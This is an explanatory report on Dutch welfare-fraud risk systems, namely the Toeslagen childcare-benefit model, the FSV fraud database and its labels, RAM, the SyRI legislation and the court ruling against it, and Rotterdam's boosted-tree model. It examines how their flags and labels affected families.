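The researchers also did not assess whether the selection had been justified or the decision correct. They argued that the law and the available information had changed too much since then for a fair second judgment. The data could therefore look the same for a caseworker who stopped a benefit over a trivial omission and one who stopped a baseless claim, if both had sent the same letters.

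Caseworkers treated the two groups similarly, but this does not show that knowing the reason for a check made no difference. Although caseworkers could see from a high award why the agency might want to check it, the amount only explained why a mistake would be expensive, not where the mistake might be. They therefore had no specific doubt to put to parents in the comparison group either.

The two professors endorsed the report but wrote that caseworkers might have been unnecessarily harsh towards all the groups. They advised the agency to work out what "harshness" means in a manual review and what causes it.

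### How much harm came from the flag

The damage to a family depended on its chance of a review, the chance that the review went badly, and the amount of money at stake if it did. The model directly affected the chance of a review. It selected about 4,400 childcare applications a year, when more than half a million households received the benefit. Reviews of this kind were therefore rare for most families, but a poor single parent near the top of the ranking had a realistic chance of one. Once a review began, the outcome depended largely on how strict the rules and the people applying them were.

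Some evidence suggests that the rules caused most of the harm. In October 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on the complaints of three parents. It considered the criteria for selecting people for checks neutral and objectively justified in their cases, but found that officials' harsh treatment of them after selection had indirectly discriminated on grounds of race. Three cases are too few to show that the same was true for everyone the model selected, and the regulator had already judged one of the model's indicators discriminatory.

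The sample for the 2024 study also suggests that the model was not the main source of harm. The government had recognised as victims of the scandal 146 of the 500 childcare applicants selected by the model and 145 of the 500 in the comparison group. These figures exclude the category made up entirely of recognised victims.

Being recognised as a victim is a poor measure of harm, however. Of the roughly 80,000 people the model selected for either benefit, about 5,500 have been recognised as victims, but their troubles may have come from a different check or a different year. Even among the 100 sampled childcare applicants whose benefit did not change after the model selected them, 26 were recognised victims. The government also seems to have recognised too many people. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports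 that, according to the newspaper NRC's sources, at least 20,000 parents received compensation they were not due. Errors of that size could hide a real difference between the two groups or create a false one.

The strict rules did not determine who was reviewed. A parliamentary committee of inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatised people. If Toeslagen had picked the same number of applications at random, caseworkers would have applied the same rules to families with a wider range of incomes and household types. They would probably also have stopped fewer benefits, because the model had learned to find applications that fared badly in a review. If Toeslagen had kept the model but not its all-or-nothing approach, which it has since dropped, the same single parents would still have faced the delay and the letters, but a small mistake would have cost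 them less.

The 2024 study cannot separate these effects, because the agency already regarded the people in both of its groups as high-risk. Comparing high-risk applications with the randomly selected ones that Toeslagen also reviewed would come closer to separating them. If caseworkers stopped benefits equally often for random and high-risk cases when parents had failed to prove the same things, the rules would be the main cause of the harm after selection. If caseworkers were more lenient with the random cases, the "high risk" label would have contributed to the harm.

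## Fraud labels that lost their meaning between offices

The "high risk" label applied to an application and should have had no effect after the review, but other marks were attached to a person and stayed in the records for years. Officials in one office set these marks to note a suspicion or to send a file to the right colleague, and officials in another office took them as proof. As a result, parents could lose a payment plan although nobody had established that they had cheated.

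### One database, several meanings

From 2013 the tax authority recorded signs of possible fraud in a database called FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, or fraud signalling facility). The authority shut it down in February 2020 because the database did not comply with privacy law. *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), a report by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, covers the 9,084 people whom Toeslagen entered in FSV between 2014 and 2019. PwC studied 450 of their files and scaled up the results, so many of its figures are estimates. It did not assess whether the suspicions were justified.

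The meaning of a database entry depended on which office had made it. At Toeslagen, an employee at the fraud desk decided whether a signal deserved investigation before entering it. The tax departments for private individuals and small businesses entered signals first and assessed them later. If they found nothing worth investigating, they closed the entry but left it visible. In the early years about 4,500 employees could read the database, and the departments had no common instructions for using it.

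Until 2017 Toeslagen also used FSV to track its work, so it entered people whom nobody suspected of anything. It filed them under "information requests", a category meant for questions from other public bodies. One of PwC's examples is a person who phoned to ask how much longer a check would take, because the missing advances were causing money trouble. Another is a homeowner who discovered that someone had been collecting rent benefit in his name. Information requests made up about 20 percent of the entries. PwC could not trace the signal's source for another 10 percent.

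In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (2025), Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe analysed the scandal with methods from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from how the parts of a system interact. The first of the three mechanisms they identified was a lack of control coordination. Several departments registered and updated signals in one database, FSV, by different standards, and caseworkers could not tell who had registered or changed a signal because FSV kept no log of this. The analysis takes some of its central facts from PwC, so it explains PwC's findings more than it independently supports them.

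### The "1x1" box

One box in an FSV entry was labelled "1x1", after the team of debt collectors who handled cases outside the automatic process. Toeslagen ticked it to signal possible fraud, but the collectors took it to mean proven fraud. Enbergs and colleagues call this second mechanism "mental model misalignment", meaning that people who work with the same signal understand it differently and get too little feedback to notice.

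The misunderstanding mattered when a parent could not afford the standard repayment plan of 24 monthly instalments. She could ask for a personal plan based on her means, or for a debt settlement with all her creditors. The collectors were supposed to ask Toeslagen's supervision team whether she was to blame for the debt. When busy, some collectors checked FSV themselves instead, and could refuse her request just because the "1x1" box was ticked.

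Staff sometimes ticked a separate box labelled "fraud" even after finding that the person had been entitled to the benefit. PwC broke down the use of both boxes by the origin of the entry.

| Origin of the entry | "1x1" ticked | "Fraud" ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud signal | 47% | 44% |
| Information request | 36% | 29% |
| Unknown | 67% | 67% |

Staff had ticked the boxes most often on entries for which PwC could find no grounds. Some of these entries may have come from the database's predecessor or been sent in bulk by the collectors.

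The "1x1" box was ticked for 4,108 people, and about 1,000 of them were refused a personal plan or a debt settlement. PwC thought it likely that the box had repeatedly been the reason, but could not prove the link in every case. About half of the refusals concerned people whom Toeslagen had entered in the fraud database because of an information request. Most of these requests came from collectors asking about parents who wanted a payment plan, so a high number of refusals in this group is unsurprising. But this also meant that a parent could end up in the fraud database by asking for a payment plan. If someone then ticked "1x1", a collector who looked her up could mistake a colleague's question for proof of fraud.

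### Deliberate intent or gross negligence

The formal ground for refusing a personal plan was *opzet of grove schuld* (deliberate intent or gross negligence). Owing money was not a sign of either, since about a third of recipients had to repay some or all of their benefits, according to Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's work instruction for applying the label, *Werkinstructie bepalen Opzet of Grove Schuld (OGS) (TG304)* (2017).

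The same fraud label covered two legal questions. The first was whether a person had deliberately or very carelessly applied for money she had no right to. If she had, Toeslagen could fine her 25 or 50 percent of the amount, and the official had to write a memo that a second official would normally check. The second was whether she was to blame for letting the debt arise, which decided whether she could have a personal repayment plan. PwC found that staff treated the two questions as one. For about 1,000 people labelled as being to blame for their debt, it found no report explaining why.

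One criterion was whether the parent had answered earlier requests for information. A parent who left out a document during the reviews described in the previous section, and received no reminder, could therefore lose the benefit and later seem to blame for the debt.

From February 2016, collectors treated every childcare debt above €3,000 a year as the result of intent or gross negligence, without further checks, under a new procedure meant to clear a backlog of requests for personal payment plans. Until then, staff had assessed blame whenever a request included a childcare debt above €1,500. Under the new procedure, parents who owed less than €3,000 would get a plan based on what they could pay. The amounts changed over the years, and in 2021 the government's internal auditor, Auditdienst Rijk, investigated them because the ministry did not fully know which had applied when.

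A parent with the label had to repay everything within 24 months. The average yearly reduction in childcare benefit after selection by the model was €4,488, and repaying a debt of that size took €187 a month. Under a personal plan, a parent who could afford only €50 a month would have paid €1,200 over two years. The tax authority would then have stopped pursuing the rest, though it could still deduct that amount from later benefits for three years.

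Dienst Toeslagen counted how often people whom the model had selected received the label or a fine.

| | Childcare benefit | Rent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews after selection | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Intent label | 3,085 (11.8%) | 612 (0.9%) |
| Fine | 136 (0.5%) | 34 (0.05%) |

The label was almost thirteen times as common after a childcare review. Dienst Toeslagen suggests the debt threshold may explain this, since childcare benefit involves larger sums. The average childcare reduction was well above €3,000, so an ordinary correction could produce a debt large enough to trigger the label. For other benefits, the collectors looked at the size and number of repayment demands.

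The threshold is probably not the whole explanation, because fines, which required a written case, were also about ten times as common for childcare. Larger sums may have drawn more attention from investigators. But there were about 23 labels for every childcare fine, which suggests that officials seldom made a case for punishing the parents they labelled. The figures also do not show that the model's selection led to the label, since a later debt or a different check could have led to it.

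### Marks that brought people back for review

Toeslagen could put people it had entered in FSV on the fraud team's monitoring list, which sent every application or change they made to manual review. PwC counted 4,343 people on the list, who stayed there for an average of 4.8 years. The computer normally processed changes almost immediately, but 3,849 people waited more than 30 days for a review and 308 waited more than a year.

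Investigators had concluded that about 1,200 of the 9,084 people were entitled to the benefit they had received. About 400 of these stayed on the monitoring list anyway. A caseworker who wanted to know whether a suspicion still applied might have had to search several systems. PwC used about ten systems to reconstruct each file.

The third mechanism Enbergs and colleagues describe is a runaway feedback loop, a process that amplifies its own effects. Officials checked people on the list more often and so had more opportunities to find fraud, rightly or wrongly. Until 2019 Toeslagen also used data from the list to train and test its risk models.

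The loop could have kept growing only if the models also brought new people onto the list, and there is little evidence that they did. As far as PwC could tell, a high score did not lead to an entry in FSV. In its 2024 comparison of files, Dienst Toeslagen found that within a year of their review, it had entered 28 of the 1,200 applicants selected by the model in FSV, compared with 34 of 1,200 in the comparison group. The list clearly kept people under suspicion for a long time, and their cases helped to train a model that scored everyone else, but it is much less certain that the list increased the number of suspects.

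After a review, ordinary caseworkers could similarly mark a person for "different handling" (*afwijkend behandelen*), which sent every later application or change by that person to manual review. In the 2024 study, they had applied this mark in 233 of 600 childcare files selected by the model and 186 of 600 in the comparison group. For rent benefit the figures were 214 and 90 of 600, but everyone in that comparison group had been reviewed because of an earlier mark.

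Caseworkers' use of the mark depended more on the outcome of the review for people the model selected than for the comparison group, which the childcare totals don't show. When caseworkers stopped a benefit, they marked 91 of 100 people the model had selected, against 51 of 100 in the comparison group. When they left the benefit unchanged, they marked 3 of 100, against 27. Weighted to match the actual mix of outcomes, these rates mean that caseworkers set the mark after 43 to 49 percent of the model's childcare reviews, or about 11,000 to 13,000 times.

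Dienst Toeslagen explains that the mark could prevent people from undoing the result of a review, presumably by submitting the same application again. That is a sensible purpose after a benefit has been stopped, and caseworkers usually recorded a reason. But the instructions were unclear about when to use the mark, and the agency regarded people who had it as "high risk". Caseworkers rarely asked them for new proof, doing so in 7 of the 233 childcare files. The agency has since deleted all marks more than a year old.

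### Error scores in fraud investigations

The model's risk scores were estimates of error, but outside the monthly selection other officials used them as part of the case for suspecting fraud. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) found that Toeslagen's screening team, which assessed tips about organised abuse, added the scores to 41 of the 79 preliminary assessments that PwC examined. These covered more than 9,000 people.

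The scores helped decide the outcome in three of the assessments, which concerned 139 people. Toeslagen also used them to pick addresses for joint inspections with other public bodies. It proposed 107 addresses at least partly because of a score, and 56 of those only because of the score. Another body had to select the same address before an inspection could go ahead. Benefits changed at 11 of the 107 addresses.

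PwC concluded that this wider use had not directly led to corrections or stopped benefits, but had helped officials to select and prioritise cases. In a letter of June 2023, the Ministerie van Financiën described one investigation whose order had named the scores as a reason. Officials examined 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them. PwC's conclusion holds because officials made those decisions after an investigation, but the investigation might never have started without the scores.

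PwC found no sign that Toeslagen had passed scores to other parts of the tax authority or to other public bodies. Staff refused requests from outside the agency but granted occasional requests from colleagues inside it. Because staff kept no record of these requests and PwC did not search individual mailboxes, the full extent of the sharing is unknown.

### RAM and the spreadsheets without reasons

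An older system left even poorer records. From 1998 until May 2018 the tax authority used RAM (*Risico Analyse Model*), a database with information on citizens and companies. Inspectors could make any risk selection they liked, without checks, and export the results as a spreadsheet. The accounting firm KPMG investigated RAM and reported in February 2025 that record-keeping had been too poor to determine what harm the use of RAM had done. Based on the report, the government accepted that RAM had broken the privacy, security and archiving rules of the time.

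The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) relied on KPMG's findings because so much other information had disappeared. In *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025), it concluded that the tax authority had processed personal data unlawfully and secured it badly. It called some of the processing discriminatory because nobody had objectively justified distinctions such as those based on nationality. The tax authority had also evaded supervision by never reporting the system, although the law required it to. The regulator thought a heavy sanction would have been fitting but imposed none, mainly because the violations were more than seven years old.

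The regulator roughly estimated that inspectors had made 500,000 selections. KPMG found spreadsheets from 1,170 of them, including 14 based on nationality. The tax authority then examined those 14, which listed 57,304 people, and the Ministerie van Financiën reported the results in January 2026. Ten of the lists contained people with ties to Bulgaria and dated from 14 May 2013, the day parliament debated the Bulgarian benefit fraud. The ministry thinks they were probably made to inform that debate. The tax authority had assessed 3,751 people on the 14 lists differently from their tax returns, and it found a tax reason for selecting all but 13 of them. The ministry considered unequal treatment unlikely and saw no ground for redress, although it could not rule out that the lists had violated fundamental rights.

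A tax reason found years later shows that an inspector could have selected the return without the list, but the list may still have played a part. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens objected that the surviving spreadsheets were too few to be representative and that the tax authority had looked only for financial harm. The regulator considers it discrimination to put people on a list because of their origin without an objective justification, even if they lose no money.

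People on the Bulgarian lists were also more likely than other recipients to have had benefits stopped or to have been on a monitoring list. The Ministerie van Financiën suggests that the general measures against fraud at the time may explain this, and it found no evidence that benefits staff had used the spreadsheets. By January 2026, a search of the tax authority's shared drives had found about 5,900 more of these spreadsheets. The ministry was waiting for the search to finish before deciding whether to investigate them too.

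## SyRI: a risk model kept secret by law

The government deliberately withheld the reasons for SyRI's selections, whereas officials could not explain many of the RAM selections because of poor record-keeping. The SyRI legislation, in force from 2014, required everyone who saw the data in a SyRI report to keep it confidential. It did not require the ministry to publish its risk model or notify the people it reported. The government refused to publish the model and did not show it even to the judges deciding whether the system was lawful.

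Dutch investigators were matching files to detect welfare fraud before the SyRI legislation existed. In 2005 a project called Waterproof used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved their file matching into a closed environment known as the "black box", which they used until 2010. According to Çapkurt and Schuurmans, legal scholars who annotated the SyRI judgment, the legislature created the system under heavy political pressure to fight fraud effectively.

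### A project from request to investigation

In court, the State illustrated how a project worked with the example of a person who receives welfare as a single householder and healthcare benefit as a married person. The municipality pays the welfare and the tax authority pays the healthcare benefit, so neither would notice the contradiction in its own files.

To compare their records, the two bodies had to form an alliance and send a request to the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment. The benefit agencies UWV and SVB, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could also take part. The request included the project's aim and duration, the data each body would supply, and the indicators and risk model the alliance wanted to use. Each body judged whether its own data were necessary. A national steering group, the LSI, gave non-binding advice, and the minister announced approved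 projects in the Government Gazette.

The bodies could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, fines, permits and whether someone had to take a civic integration course. For health insurance, they could supply only whether a person was insured. In its advice to the government on the draft decree, printed in Staatscourant (2014), the Council of State found it difficult to think of personal data that the list left out.

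The Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities, combined the files. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and kept a key that linked each code to a person. It then ran the coded records through the risk model. If the welfare recipient's contradictory records scored high enough, they counted as a "potential hit". The foundation decoded the data on the hits, sent it to the inspectorate's analysis unit, and had to destroy its own files within four weeks.

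The analysts looked for innocent explanations and decided who merited investigation. The minister then sent a risk report on each of those people to the participating bodies that needed it, and the police or prosecutors could ask for it too. If the analysts dropped a case, the ministry had to destroy the data within four weeks. A report could stay in a register for two years.

In the example, the municipality would then investigate the welfare recipient under its ordinary powers. It could not stop the benefit based on the report alone. It had to tell the minister what it found, so that the inspectorate could adjust the model.

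### What the officials and the residents knew

The legislation gave the receiving officials much more information than the people they investigated.

| Information | Receiving body | Person concerned |
|---|---|---|
| That a project was running | Yes | Through the Government Gazette, and sometimes a letter |
| That a risk report existed | Yes | Only by asking to consult the register, or if an investigation followed |
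| The data behind the report | Yes, as part of the report | No |
| The indicators in the model | Named in the request | No |
| The points and the cut-off | Not a required part of the report | No |

By law, a risk report contained a finding of increased risk and a risk analysis made up of "coherently presented data". Unlike a Toeslagen caseworker, a municipal investigator could therefore presumably see what had led to the selection, in this case the contradiction between the two benefits. The investigator did not necessarily learn how much weight the contradiction carried or why the model treated it as a sign of fraud.

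Some participating bodies wanted to know more about the system. According to minutes from April 2018, published as LSI (2018), the ministry had given UWV a presentation on SyRI, and the tax authority and SVB then signed up for one too. The tax authority had by then taken part in a SyRI project. The mayor of Rotterdam had also asked the ministry to explain how SyRI was used. The officials who handled the reports may have been better informed than their organisations, but the legislation did not ensure that they were.

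Residents could at best learn that a search was under way. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018), a public notice, announced that the city would combine the data of all households in two neighbourhoods from 25 June 2018 and carry out checks for a year from October. It described the combined data as anonymous and said they would be destroyed within four weeks if the system reported nothing unusual. A resident who became the subject of a report was not told, so had no particular reason to ask for the register.

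### What the projects produced

Between 2008 and 2014, 22 of 160 joint anti-fraud projects used SyRI or its forerunners. A minister's letter in the Tweede Kamer's papers gives results for 21 of them, because one was still running. Under the new legislation there were only five projects, two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. The trade magazine Computable (2020) reported that problems with execution or technology had hampered SyRI in these cities.

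Capelle, a town of 66,000 next to Rotterdam, has the most detailed public record. The association of Dutch municipalities, VNG, helped run the project there and wrote the evaluation. According to VNG's *Kwetsbare buurten in Capelle aan den IJssel* (2018), the team began its checks in April 2016 without SyRI because the Inlichtingenbureau could not process the data for Capelle and Eindhoven at the same time. The team instead used its members' own records and what VNG calls "professional intuition".

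The team examined 113 addresses. The participating bodies stopped benefits, reclaimed money and imposed fines, for a combined total of about €498,000. Of this, €240,000 was estimated future savings, and €105,000 came from corrections to childcare benefit.

None of this money can be credited to SyRI. The 113 files were not SyRI cases, as Buitenweg and Van Ark (2018) established in *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)*, a written exchange between a member of parliament and the state secretary for social affairs. SyRI had separately generated 137 risk reports on individuals, which led to 41 addresses for the team. An early press report had treated the 113 files as SyRI cases and noted that 62 of them had revealed no violation, but that figure does not measure SyRI's accuracy.

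The fate of the 41 addresses emerged only after more than a year. In 2018 Van Ark, the state secretary, wrote that the project data had been destroyed as the rules required, so nobody could reconstruct the whole procedure. She also admitted that the Inlichtingenbureau had kept its source files for Capelle and Eindhoven almost a year and a half too long. In *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2019), she explained that the SyRI reports had played no part in the investigations because some data fields had been filled in incorrectly.

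A draft of the evaluation, which the ministry had published by mistake, gave another reason. It stated that the SyRI addresses had led to no further investigation because most of the information was already known or out of date. Some of it concerned a bank account held by an administrator, someone who manages another person's money. In *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2020), the state secretary said she could not find out why the final version omitted this passage. She confirmed that, as far as she could trace, no investigation in Capelle had followed from a SyRI report.

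Both explanations may be true, since fields filled in wrongly can produce false contradictions. If the draft was right, the episode also shows a benefit of giving officials the data behind a flag, because the team could recognise an administrator's account and leave the person alone.

The Capelle results also make the earlier project results hard to interpret, because a team that used SyRI could have found its cases in other ways. Van Ark later conceded that SyRI had not proved efficient and effective.

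### The arguments in court

In March 2018 a coalition of civil society organisations, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the State. The trade union federation FNV joined them. Two authors also sued as private citizens, but The Hague District Court declared their claims inadmissible because they had given no facts linking them personally to data processing in SyRI, a link that secrecy makes hard to prove. The case went ahead because some of the organisations were entitled to sue in the general interest.

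The State argued that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew the model and its indicators. Van Ark had told parliament in 2018 that publication would reveal the system's method to potential offenders, and that the interest in detecting fraud outweighed the general interest in openness. Whether disclosure helps people evade detection depends on what an agency discloses, and the State gave no evidence on this that the court could check.

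The State also played down the consequences of a report, saying it was only a reason to look further and that a person could object to any sanction that followed. It said SyRI only compared existing facts to find discrepancies, using "a simple decision tree". The system was not self-learning, according to the State, and did not predict whether someone would commit an offence. The State also argued that the use of codes, the fixed list of data and the limits on storage protected people who were not reported.

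The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that searched the records of large groups of people without prior suspicion. They believed it used data mining and deep learning, techniques that find patterns in large amounts of data. They also argued that a report significantly affected a person even if no sanction followed, and that the analysts' removal of false hits was too little human involvement to matter.

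The claimants' other main objection was that the State used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which the State confirmed at the hearing. They argued that extra checks there would uncover extra irregularities, which would seem to confirm the districts' reputation and stigmatise even residents who were never reported. Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, submitted a brief supporting them.

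### Why the court could not identify the model

The judges could not decide which description of SyRI was right, because the State had not disclosed the model or given them any other information they could verify. They worked on the assumption that SyRI did not use deep learning or data mining at the time. But the legislation allowed both, and also allowed the inspectorate to change the model.

The State's disclosures left basic questions about the model open. The State described it as a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question, but also told the court that the model gave points for each indicator and compared the score with a cut-off. That sounds more like the scorecard Toeslagen used. The two methods can be combined, but someone trying to explain a result would need to know how.

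According to the State, an indicator received more points the less likely it was to occur, but rare circumstances are not necessarily suspicious. In an invented example, 10 out of 10,000 households have one unusual circumstance and 1 of those 10 is committing fraud, while 200 households have another and 50 of those 200 are committing fraud. The first circumstance would receive more points because it is rarer, although fraud is more common among households with the second (25 percent against 10 percent).

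Rarity was only one factor in the score, and the State said that the inspectorate had validated the model and verified its indicators in practice. The court had no way to check this or to tell whether SyRI linked fraud to poverty or an immigration background.

### The fair balance test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". To be necessary, the interference must meet a pressing social need, strike a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion, and pursue its aim in the least intrusive way available.

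On 5 February 2020 the court accepted SyRI's aim and the need for it. Nobody had disputed the State's figures, which included €153 million in social security fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI had achieved nothing, but the court said the State did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

The court found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. It reasoned that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no sanction followed, since the report could stay in the register for two years without that person's knowledge. The court had difficulty seeing how people could defend themselves against a report when they could not learn which facts counted as signs of risk. People whose data had produced no report also could not check whether the State had been right to use that data.

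The court faulted the legislation for not providing insight into the indicators and the model, "or at least" further legal safeguards to compensate for this. It did not hold that secrecy was unlawful in itself. The existing safeguards were not enough to compensate. Analysts removed false hits, but their method for making the final selection was also secret. The data protection authority could supervise the system only in a general way and after the fact.

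No independent party assessed a project as a whole before it began. Each participant considered only the data it held, so none had to ask whether combining all the files was proportionate. The steering group could not make up for this, because its members had an interest in catching fraud and its advice was not binding. The inspectorate sat on the steering group, could take part in projects and carried out the final analysis. The State had assessed the privacy risks when it drafted the legislation, but did not explain why it had not assessed them for each project.

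The court did not specify which safeguards would have been enough. Its objections suggest that an independent body with full access to the model could have helped by confidentially checking the indicators and their effects before each project. Such a check might have protected residents from a discriminatory model, but it would not have told a welfare recipient why she was the subject of a report.

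### What the court decided and what it left open

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| May public bodies use risk profiles for supervision? | Yes, this does not in itself violate Article 8 |
| Did the SyRI legislation strike a fair balance? | No |
| Was it clear enough to serve as a basis in law? | Left open |
| Did it breach specific articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law? | Left open |
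| Was a risk report a prohibited automated decision? | Left open |
| Did the State have to disclose the models used in two projects? | Claim dismissed |
| Did it have to destroy all SyRI data? | Claim dismissed |

The GDPR in principle prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court found that a risk report had a significant effect, but did not decide whether it otherwise met the definition of such a decision or fell under an exception, because the legislation already breached Article 8 of the Convention. It dismissed the claim for disclosure of the risk models, partly because the claimants could seek them through administrative law. It added that the breach of Article 8 did not oblige the State to disclose them.

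The court declared only the provisions on SyRI to have no binding effect. It left standing the section of the same act that lets public bodies share data against fraud. It also distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which judges had accepted file matching. Those cases involved limited sets of data and profiles justified by objective criteria. Some accounts overstate the ruling, such as Nazir's *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, which says the government had to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis.

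Other risk models and data sharing continued. Minutes released by Rijksoverheid (2022) show that the tax authority, UWV and the inspectorate planned to continue one joint project from July 2020 under the surviving section. According to the union federation FNV, several municipalities kept using a separate fraud scorecard after the judgment.

### How critics and defenders read the judgment

In *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor*, Human Rights Watch (2020) welcomed the judgment as an order to halt SyRI. The court issued no separate prohibition, but the practical effect was the same because SyRI had lost its legal basis. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reported that Alston called the ruling a clear victory for people worried about digital welfare systems. A commentary on OpenGlobalRights predicted that the ruling would also be influential abroad.

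The government emphasised what the court had permitted. In the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), Van Ark announced that she would not appeal, partly because SyRI had produced poor results. No projects were running by then. She called data analysis and algorithms legitimate, said that risk-based supervision had to continue, and planned a new instrument with better safeguards. The claimants took a stricter view. In Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), a letter about a new data-sharing bill, they told the cabinet that SyRI had failed because it had too few limits and no effective protection against abuse.

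The judgment supports both readings, since it approved the legislation's aim but rejected the legislation. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, criticised the court's reasoning. The court had interpreted the Convention using GDPR principles, such as transparency and collecting no more data than necessary, although the Convention and the GDPR belong to separate legal systems. They thought the court could have applied the GDPR directly. They also objected that it had skipped the question of whether the legislation was clear enough, which made secrecy look like a defect that sufficient safeguards could fix.

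They read the judgment as requiring governments to tell people about their involvement in such a system and their risk scores. The court did not go that far. It left room for compensating safeguards and refused to order disclosure. Their broader objection is more persuasive, because knowing how a model works does not settle whether the government should treat the residents of poor neighbourhoods as possible fraudsters. The court noted the risk of bias but examined it as a problem of insufficient insight and safeguards, and did not decide whether SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

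## Rotterdam's model: hundreds of variables and no readable reason

Rotterdam eventually gave outsiders its risk model, which the State had refused to do with SyRI's, but it was still hard to say why the model had picked a particular person. The city used the model from a pilot in 2017 until 2021 to choose welfare recipients for re-examination, a check on whether someone is still entitled to the benefit. The model scored about 30,000 recipients a year and selected around 1,000 on average. The city re-examined up to 6,000 people a year and chose the others through random samples or themed checks, such as checks on single men in one neighbourhood.

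### What went into the model

The consulting firm Accenture and a local university of applied sciences began work on the first version with city staff in August 2016. Accenture's contract ended in 2018, and the city took over. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team's own account, the model had to predict "unlawful" cases. The team counted a past case as unlawful if an investigation had led the city to reclaim money or to change or end the benefit. Like the Toeslagen model, Rotterdam's did not estimate the risk of deliberate fraud, in its case because the records often could not establish intent.

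An early version of the model associated living in Breda or Suriname with unlawful benefits. The city would never have granted a benefit to someone with an address in either place, so investigators had most likely discovered where these recipients really lived and corrected the records. Because the pattern was useless for finding new cases, the team reconstructed what the city had known about each person just before the investigation began.

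The version used in 2020 and 2021 was trained on 12,707 past investigations, about half of which had found something wrong. Its 315 variables included age, gender and neighbourhood, but also the length of a person's last relationship, whether they played sports and how often they had emailed the city. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), first published in WIRED, 54 of the variables recorded caseworkers' subjective judgments, such as whether someone's clothing suited a job application.

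Some of this information lost its meaning before it reached the model. The software stored a 1 if a caseworker wrote a comment and a 0 if the field was empty. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as a note saying the opposite. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would help produce a risk score. Another variable gave each spoken language a number, and about half the people in the data had the number 0. When journalists asked what 0 stood for, the city did not know.

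### How boosted trees produce a score

The project team tried several techniques, including a form of regression, the family of methods that Toeslagen's model belonged to. The city ended up using gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. In each tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a person leads to a number. The software builds one tree from past cases, then builds each new tree to correct the remaining errors. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each. To score someone, it ran the person's data through every tree, added up the 500 numbers and converted the total to a score between 0 and 1.

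An invented model with only two trees is enough to show the difficulty. Everyone starts at 0.30, and each tree adds or subtracts something. (The conversion at the end is left out for simplicity.)

| Tree | Path through the tree | Number added |
|---|---|---|
| First | Lives alone | 0 |
| First | Shares a home, under two years on benefits | +0.20 |
| First | Shares a home, two years or more on benefits | −0.05 |
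| Second | Under 35, lives alone | +0.05 |
| Second | Under 35, shares a home | +0.10 |
| Second | 35 or over, lives alone | 0 |
| Second | 35 or over, shares a home | −0.10 |

Anna is 28 and has received benefits for a year. She would score 0.35 living alone, but she scores 0.60 with a flatmate. Bert is 50 and has received benefits for ten years. He scores 0.30 alone and 0.15 with a flatmate. Sharing a home therefore raises Anna's score by 0.25 and lowers Bert's by 0.15. A scorecard would need a single number of points for sharing a home, so it could not match both changes. Using the average, a rise of 0.05, would understate Anna's increase and raise Bert's score when it should fall.

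One person's score is also hard to divide among the variables. Suppose Anna, who has a flatmate, asks why she scores 0.30 more than Bert, who lives alone. They differ in age, time on benefits and living arrangement. If an analyst changes Bert's details to Anna's one at a time, starting with the living arrangement, that step lowers the score by 0.15 and the other two raise it by 0.45. If the analyst changes the living arrangement last, that step raises the score by 0.25. Both calculations are correct, but in the first the flatmate lowers Anna's score, while in the second the flatmate accounts for most of the gap between her and Bert.

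An official could print out all eight combinations for a model with two trees and three facts about each person, but nobody can do that for 315 variables. The project team found that the model it tested in 2017 had 367 variables available, used 97 and relied mainly on nine. It warned that the others were not worthless, since there are often many ways to reach a similarly good prediction. The city retrained the model every year, so a new version could pick much the same people using different variables.

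Anyone with the model file can still change one entry in a person's record and see how the score changes. Lenders use methods that estimate how much each variable contributes to the result. But someone has to run such a calculation and decide which comparison to make.

### How journalists rebuilt the model

Lighthouse Reports and its partners sent more than 100 freedom of information requests to authorities in a dozen countries, according to *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. It also handed over the trained model after months of negotiation, facing a possible court case.

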